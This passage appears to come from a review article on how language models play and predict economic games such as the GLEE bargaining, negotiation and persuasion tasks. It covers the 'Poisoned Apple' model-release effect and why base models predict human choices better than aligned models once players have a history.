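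Each player chose between two options 100 times and saw the results of both after each choice. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky option gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points per choice. People chose the risky option 71% of the time and the LLMs 74% to 90%, so both behaved as if they underestimated the rare loss.

The similarity disappeared when the researchers looked at the order of choices. After a large loss, the LLMs avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it almost as if the loss hadn't happened. People's reaction was weakest three rounds after the loss and then grew again. Across four tasks, always choosing whichever option had just paid more would have matched 78% to 91% of the LLMs' choices, but only 67% of people's. An LLM can therefore match people's average behaviour while learning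 in a different way, so a similar booking rate doesn't show that LLM-generated players react to a misleading expert as a person would.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six LLMs play rock-paper-scissors against bots with fixed rules, and compared them with people. One bot repeated its move after a loss, and after a win switched to the move it had just beaten. People worked out how to exploit it and finished 6.4 wins ahead on average, while the LLMs finished 6.4 wins behind. Against a second bot, which repeated its move after a win and after a loss switched to the move that beats its last one, the LLMs did better than people, by 4.5 wins to 2.0. Zheng and colleagues conclude that LLMs use human-like rules of thumb but apply them more rigidly. A rigid rule can still do well against some opponents, which is another reason to test a player against more than one.

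### Newer models

The 13 LLMs in GLEE are now well behind the best models, and newer ones have done better against people in related tasks. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *PieArena* that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students in negotiation exercises from a business-school course.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports results for persuasion that seem to contradict GLEE's. It compared newer models with elite debaters, including four world champions. Although the debaters chose the policy issues and prepared for about eight hours, the AI shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

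The different audiences largely explain the contradiction. GLEE's human sellers were trying to persuade Gemini, while the debaters were trying to persuade people. The tasks also reward different skills. A GLEE seller has to protect a reputation over 20 rounds and has few facts to offer, while the AI in the debates wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared.

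More recent GLEE results come from the GLEE Competition (2026), which ran online in August for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It scored each agent's payoff in a game against the payoffs of others in the same role and configuration. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the winning agent in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*. The agent used GPT-5.5 to write and revise its program between games, but ordinary code made nearly all the decisions during them.

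In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aglan (2026) report that an agent that never called an LLM while playing placed 26th of 71 accounts in a mixed field of people and machines. When they replayed its bargaining games, a version that followed only equilibrium theory and a version that insisted on even splits both did worse.

The ratings don't show how newer LLMs compare with people, because they depend on who else is playing. Galat and Rizoiu (2026) report in *How Far Can an Agent Push?* that their agent's bargaining rating fell by nearly 400 points within a day, although its play had not changed. None of these three entries repeats the original human comparison with a late-2026 model.

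### A model that nobody uses

If people let LLMs bargain for them, the range of available models becomes part of the game. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses the GLEE data to examine what happens when more models become available. They first posted the study in January 2026 and revised it under this title in August.

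In their model, Alice and Bob each choose an LLM to play for them, and a regulator sets the rules. The regulator can decide, for example, whether the players know each other's preferences and whether they may write freely. For each set of rules, the researchers used the average payoffs of every pair of LLMs to calculate which models Alice and Bob would choose in Nash equilibrium. The regulator then picks the rules with the fairest or most efficient equilibrium.

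The main example is a bargaining game with a regulator who wants fairness. The models available at first are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B. The fairest rules allow 12 rounds and free text but keep each player's rate of decay private. Then Alice releases a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Situation | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
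|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After it, new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, Alice would switch to the new model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bob's payoff would fall by a fifth, to 0.40. To prevent this, the regulator makes the rates of decay public. Bob then does better than he would have under the old rules, and neither player wants the new model. But Alice still ends up with 0.03 more than before its release, and Bob with 0.04 less. The researchers call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect.

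To see how common this is, Shapira and colleagues took every possible group of two to twelve of the 13 models and added each missing model in turn. This gave 53,079 simulated releases for each combination of game type and regulator goal. Many releases helped one player and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model. The share of all releases is lower, since many don't move the payoffs in opposite directions. After 43% to 53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the regulator's best choice.

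Allowing the regulator to ban one model made the effect more common in every type of game and for both goals. In bargaining with a fairness goal, the effect's share of the opposing payoff changes rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The regulator now chooses a ban and a set of rules together, and after a new model is released, the best combination may ban a different model. When the regulator could ban more models, the effect eventually became less common in most settings.

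For any given set of models, the power to ban can't lower the fairness or efficiency the regulator achieves, because the regulator can always choose to ban nothing. But it can give a new release more ways to shift money between the players.

The researchers conclude that setting market rules and controlling which models are available are "inseparable problems", and that regulators should consider them together whenever a new model appears. The example supports reviewing the rules after a release, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often real markets would have this problem. All the simulated releases reuse the same 13 models, so the 53,079 comparisons provide much less evidence than 53,079 separate releases would.

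The payoffs are also less certain than they look, because each pair of models played few games under each set of rules, on average about 25 for bargaining and only about 10 for persuasion. A small error could change which model a player prefers or which rules look fairest, especially when the fairness scores are as close as 0.976 and 0.990. The fairness scores also depend on how fairness is measured, since this study gives a failed bargain a score of 0, whereas the original GLEE paper gives it 1.

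Shapira and colleagues say their results are controlled evidence and don't show that the effect has occurred in a real market. Their setup has only two players and a regulator who knows every payoff in advance and can change the rules at once. It leaves out competition between platforms, learning over time and developers' reasons for releasing a model. Records of real transactions would help, but they would cover only the rules and models in place at the time, so they couldn't show what would have happened without the release.

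## Which language models predict people best, and why?

An LLM that plays a game differently from people may still predict their choices well, just as a chess teacher can foresee a beginner's mistake without making it. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether the training that turns an LLM into a helpful assistant makes it better or worse at predicting people's choices in GLEE and several other experiments.

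A base model is an LLM trained only to continue text. An aligned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Chatbots are aligned models, and so were the LLMs that generated players for the hotel game. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish both versions. The researchers collected 120 such pairs, in which the largest models had 72 billion parameters.

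### Reading a prediction from probabilities

An LLM writes by giving every possible next word or word fragment a probability and then choosing one. The researchers used these probabilities directly instead of having the model generate an answer. Each prompt described the game so far and ended partway through a reply, where "accept" or "reject" would come next. The prediction counted only those two words, so if a model gave "accept" a probability of 57%, "reject" 38% and everything else 5%, the predicted chance of acceptance would be 57/95, or 60%.

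This method suits base models, which can complete a half-finished reply but have not been trained to answer questions. It also preserves the difference between a 60% and a 95% chance of "accept", whereas a written answer would usually be "accept" in both cases.

The researchers compared these probabilities with 10,050 human decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, and calculated the correlation for each model. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, 0 means none, and a negative value means the model tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people rejected. In each type of game, the model with the higher correlation won the comparison with its partner. Correlation doesn't measure calibration, so a winning model's probabilities could still be far too high or too low.

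Two filters removed unreliable comparisons. Both models had to give the decision words at least 80% of the probability on average, and at least one had to reach a correlation of 0.3. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons.

### Base models win once there is a history

Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. The table lists base wins first and aligned wins second. The researchers applied the filters separately to each set of rounds, so the columns don't sum to the total.

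| Game | All rounds | Round one | Round two onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81–13 | – | – |

In a matrix game, two players each choose between two options at the same time, and their combined choices determine what each of them earns. One of the study's two matrix games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. People played each game for ten rounds.

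The margin of nearly ten to one depends on the filters. Without filters, base models won 380 of 480 comparisons, or about four to one. The comparisons also overlap, because 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models and some pairs share the same aligned model. Still, base models won most comparisons in all four types of game at every filter setting the researchers tried.

Some gaps between base and aligned models were large. In bargaining, base Llama-3.1-8B's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, while the aligned version's had a correlation of −0.03. But no model's correlation reached 0.5 in any of the three GLEE games, so even the best base models left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

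The gap between base and aligned models in predicting human decisions was wider among larger models. In bargaining, the median difference in their correlations rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. It rose from 0.35 to 0.43 in negotiation and from 0.04 to 0.11 in matrix games.

An aligned model might predict badly just because the prompt is unlike its training prompts. The researchers therefore also tried each aligned model's own chat format, and varied the wording in 14 ways. In some versions they asked for a prediction of a participant's decision, and in others they described a selfish player, a player who valued fairness or an expert in behavioural economics. Base models still predicted better across the formats and wordings that gave usable predictions, but four versions did not give them. When the prompt ended with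 a bare "Answer:", for example, base models assigned less than 10% of the probability to the decision words. Using a base model as a predictor therefore requires careful prompt design.

Base models also kept their advantage under nearly all of GLEE's rules. The exception was bargaining where the first mover's money lost 20% of its value each round; there, base models won by only 10 to 7. No pair passed the filters for persuasion games with one-time buyers, so the persuasion result applies only to buyers who remember earlier rounds.

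### Where aligned models win

Aligned models did better in round one, before the players had any history. Their lead was clear in bargaining, but in negotiation and persuasion it was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then looked at decisions with no history. The first set contained about 93,000 decisions from 2,416 matrix games that people played only once. Aligned models predicted these decisions better than base models in 57 of 71 comparisons. People's choices correlated fairly strongly with Nash equilibrium (0.62), and aligned models' predictions correlated with it more than base models' did (0.41 on average, compared with 0.28). The researchers conclude that alignment makes a model "normative", meaning that its predictions move towards what people should do according to theory or social norms. This makes the predictions more accurate when people behave that way and less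 accurate otherwise.

However, in the paper's list of results for each pair, the correlations with human choices in one-shot games range only from −0.13 to 0.16. If those figures are right, neither kind of model predicted people much better than chance, and the 57 wins mean little. Such low correlations would also be surprising if the predictions and people's choices both follow the equilibrium.

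The second set is more convincing. It contains 1,001 choices between two lotteries, and many models predicted these well. Aligned models won 62 comparisons and lost 28. Alignment seems to have helped mainly the models that were initially poor at the task. It raised Yi-34B's correlation from 0.48 to 0.82, the highest of any aligned model, but lowered Qwen2-72B's from 0.81 to 0.72. The best base model and the best aligned model therefore predicted the choices about equally well.

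### The proposed cause

To explain the pattern, the researchers point to preference training, a common part of alignment. In preference training, the model learns to give answers that earn a high reward, which stands for people's approval, without moving too far from the base model. In theory, the best solution is

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward for that answer, and $\pi^*(x)$ is the probability after training. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. The sign $\propto$ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

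As an invented example, suppose a base model gives "accept" a 60% chance, the reward for "accept" is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of "accept" start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Training multiplies them by $e^{1/0.5}$, about 7.4, which raises the odds to 11.1 and the probability to about 92%. If the base model gives "accept" only a 30% chance after a more insulting offer, training with the same rewards raises it to 76%. Training therefore shrinks the difference between the two offers from 30 percentage points to 16.

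According to the researchers, the people who rate answers prefer cooperative and fair behaviour, so training on their ratings reduces the probability of bluffing and retaliation. Players bluff and retaliate in long games, but they have nothing to retaliate for in round one.

The researchers inferred this cause from the pattern of wins and did not test it directly. The formula also explains the drop in the model's correlation with human choices, from 0.45 to about zero, only if the reward favours different answers in different situations. The researchers did not measure any rewards. If "accept" earned the same extra reward in every situation, the model would still rank the situations in the same order, and the correlation would usually fall only somewhat. Researchers could test the cause directly by aligning the same base model with several values of $\beta$ and checking whether its predictions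 get worse as $\beta$ falls.

The results are evidence that alignment doesn't simply erase what models learned about people, since that would probably make them worse at predicting lottery choices too. The researchers also suggest that one-shot games are common in training texts, and that alignment may reinforce the textbook answers to these games.

### How far the warning reaches

The researchers warn that using aligned models to simulate voters, consumers or social media users may show "idealized rather than actual human behavior". They recommend base models for interactions over several rounds and aligned models for one-shot games and individual decisions.

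The evidence doesn't fully support the warning about voters and consumers. A vote or a single purchase is closer to a one-shot choice, which aligned models predicted better in the study. All the models were open-weight, because developers of the leading commercial models don't release base versions. The decisions had only two or three options, so the results may not carry over to choosing a price. GLEE's participants played only against an LLM, although nobody told them so.

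A much larger independent study supports the general concern. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the responses of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. They measured how much probability each model gave to what a person actually did. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The gap was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling the models a participant's age, education and other details made almost no difference.

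Unlike the Technion researchers, Binz and colleagues found that base models had the advantage in every area they examined. One reason may be that their prompts contained a participant's whole session up to the response being predicted. Even a simple choice then came with a history of the same person's earlier answers, and base models had the advantage in GLEE when there was such a history. The scoring also differs, since their measure, unlike correlation, penalises overconfidence. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because they found that aligned models' most likely answers also matched people's less well.

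Further training on human data can make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, an LLM fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people better than its base model did, even in experiments it hadn't seen. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that LLM-written answers also became harder to tell from people's after training on human responses. In the hotel game, fine-tuning an aligned model on human choices likewise improved its predictions.

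### How well current models predict players

Researchers can measure how well the strongest commercial models predict people, even though these models have no public base versions to compare them with. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6. In one task, the models saw a person's earlier rounds in an economic game and predicted the next move on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5, an aligned model, did best and was off by 17.7 points on average. Centaur, an older model trained on human behaviour, was off by 23.3.

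The models ranked differently at simulating a whole population. Across nine tasks, the leading general-purpose models' predictions varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's real answers, compared with 93% for Centaur's. A model can keep its average error low by guessing near the middle, but a population simulated this way has too few unusual people. These results support the warning about simulated voters and consumers better than the game results do.

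Current LLMs also seem to have difficulty using history. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* that the best LLMs predicted players' actions almost as accurately as humans did. Human predictors used the players' motives, such as greed or dislike of risk. The LLMs did not improve over repeated rounds and could not apply what they had seen of a player to a new game.

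In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when people say one thing and do another. Forty-two students played a game like the prisoner's dilemma against AI agents and could talk with them before each round. Eight aligned open-weight models then predicted the students' choices, again from probabilities. Given only the earlier decisions, the models distinguished cooperation from defection with an AUC of 0.80, where random guessing gives 0.5. Adding the conversations did not detectably improve the predictions.

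The overall figures combine two opposite changes. In rounds where a student had announced a choice, adding that round's conversation raised accuracy from 76% to 95% if the student kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% if they broke it. The models trusted promises too much. This looks like the normative bias that the Technion researchers describe, but the experiment had no base models for comparison, so it is unclear whether alignment caused it. When students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, the models gave them a 69% chance of keeping their word, while the true rate was 40%. Giving the models a list of what each student had earlier said and then done lowered the prediction to 40%.

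### Predicting AI agents instead of people

In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (May 2026), Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart of the Technion group turned to a related problem, predicting an unfamiliar AI agent's decisions in GLEE's bargaining and negotiation games. They tried to predict whether the agent would accept an offer and what it would offer next, using up to 16 of its earlier games, without access to its prompt or code.

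The LLM-as-Observer method uses a small, unmodified LLM with one to two billion parameters. The LLM reads the public state of the game and the conversation in a prompt that leads up to the agent's next decision. The researchers discard the LLM's answer and keep its internal state, the list of numbers it computes before answering. They put these numbers in a table with the offers, the rules and a numerical summary of the conversation. TabPFN, a model for tabular data, then predicts the decision from labelled examples without retraining.

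The training examples came from the 13 LLMs in GLEE's original tournament. The researchers tested on 91 agents from a student hackathon in December 2025. All ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but differed in their prompts, code and fixed rules. The 91 agents include successive versions by the same 34 teams, so they are less varied than 91 separately built agents would be.

With 16 earlier games, adding the Observer's internal state to the table raised AUC for predicting whether people accept or reject offers from 0.791 to 0.831 in bargaining and from 0.803 to 0.852 in negotiation. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly for a prediction did worse than using the table with or without that state. In bargaining, adding the state also cut the typical error in predicting an offer on a $10,000 split by 14%, from $552 to $473. It did not clearly improve predictions of offers in negotiation, which were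 already good with the table alone.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the Observer's discarded answer would have predicted decisions as well as its internal state. In bargaining, the facts of the game alone gave an AUC of 0.756. Adding the Observer's probability of "accept" raised it to 0.767, while adding its internal state instead raised it to 0.793. In negotiation, the gap between the two was much smaller (0.831 and 0.838). The internal state therefore holds useful information that the answer leaves out, but most of the predictive power comes from the offers and rules.

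The same method might help predict people, because an aligned model that predicts poorly could still hold useful information about the game. But the study had no human players, and an agent that follows fixed rules may be easier to predict from 16 games than a person who gets bored or annoyed, or who improves with practice. Researchers would need to train the method on some people's decisions and test it on other people's.
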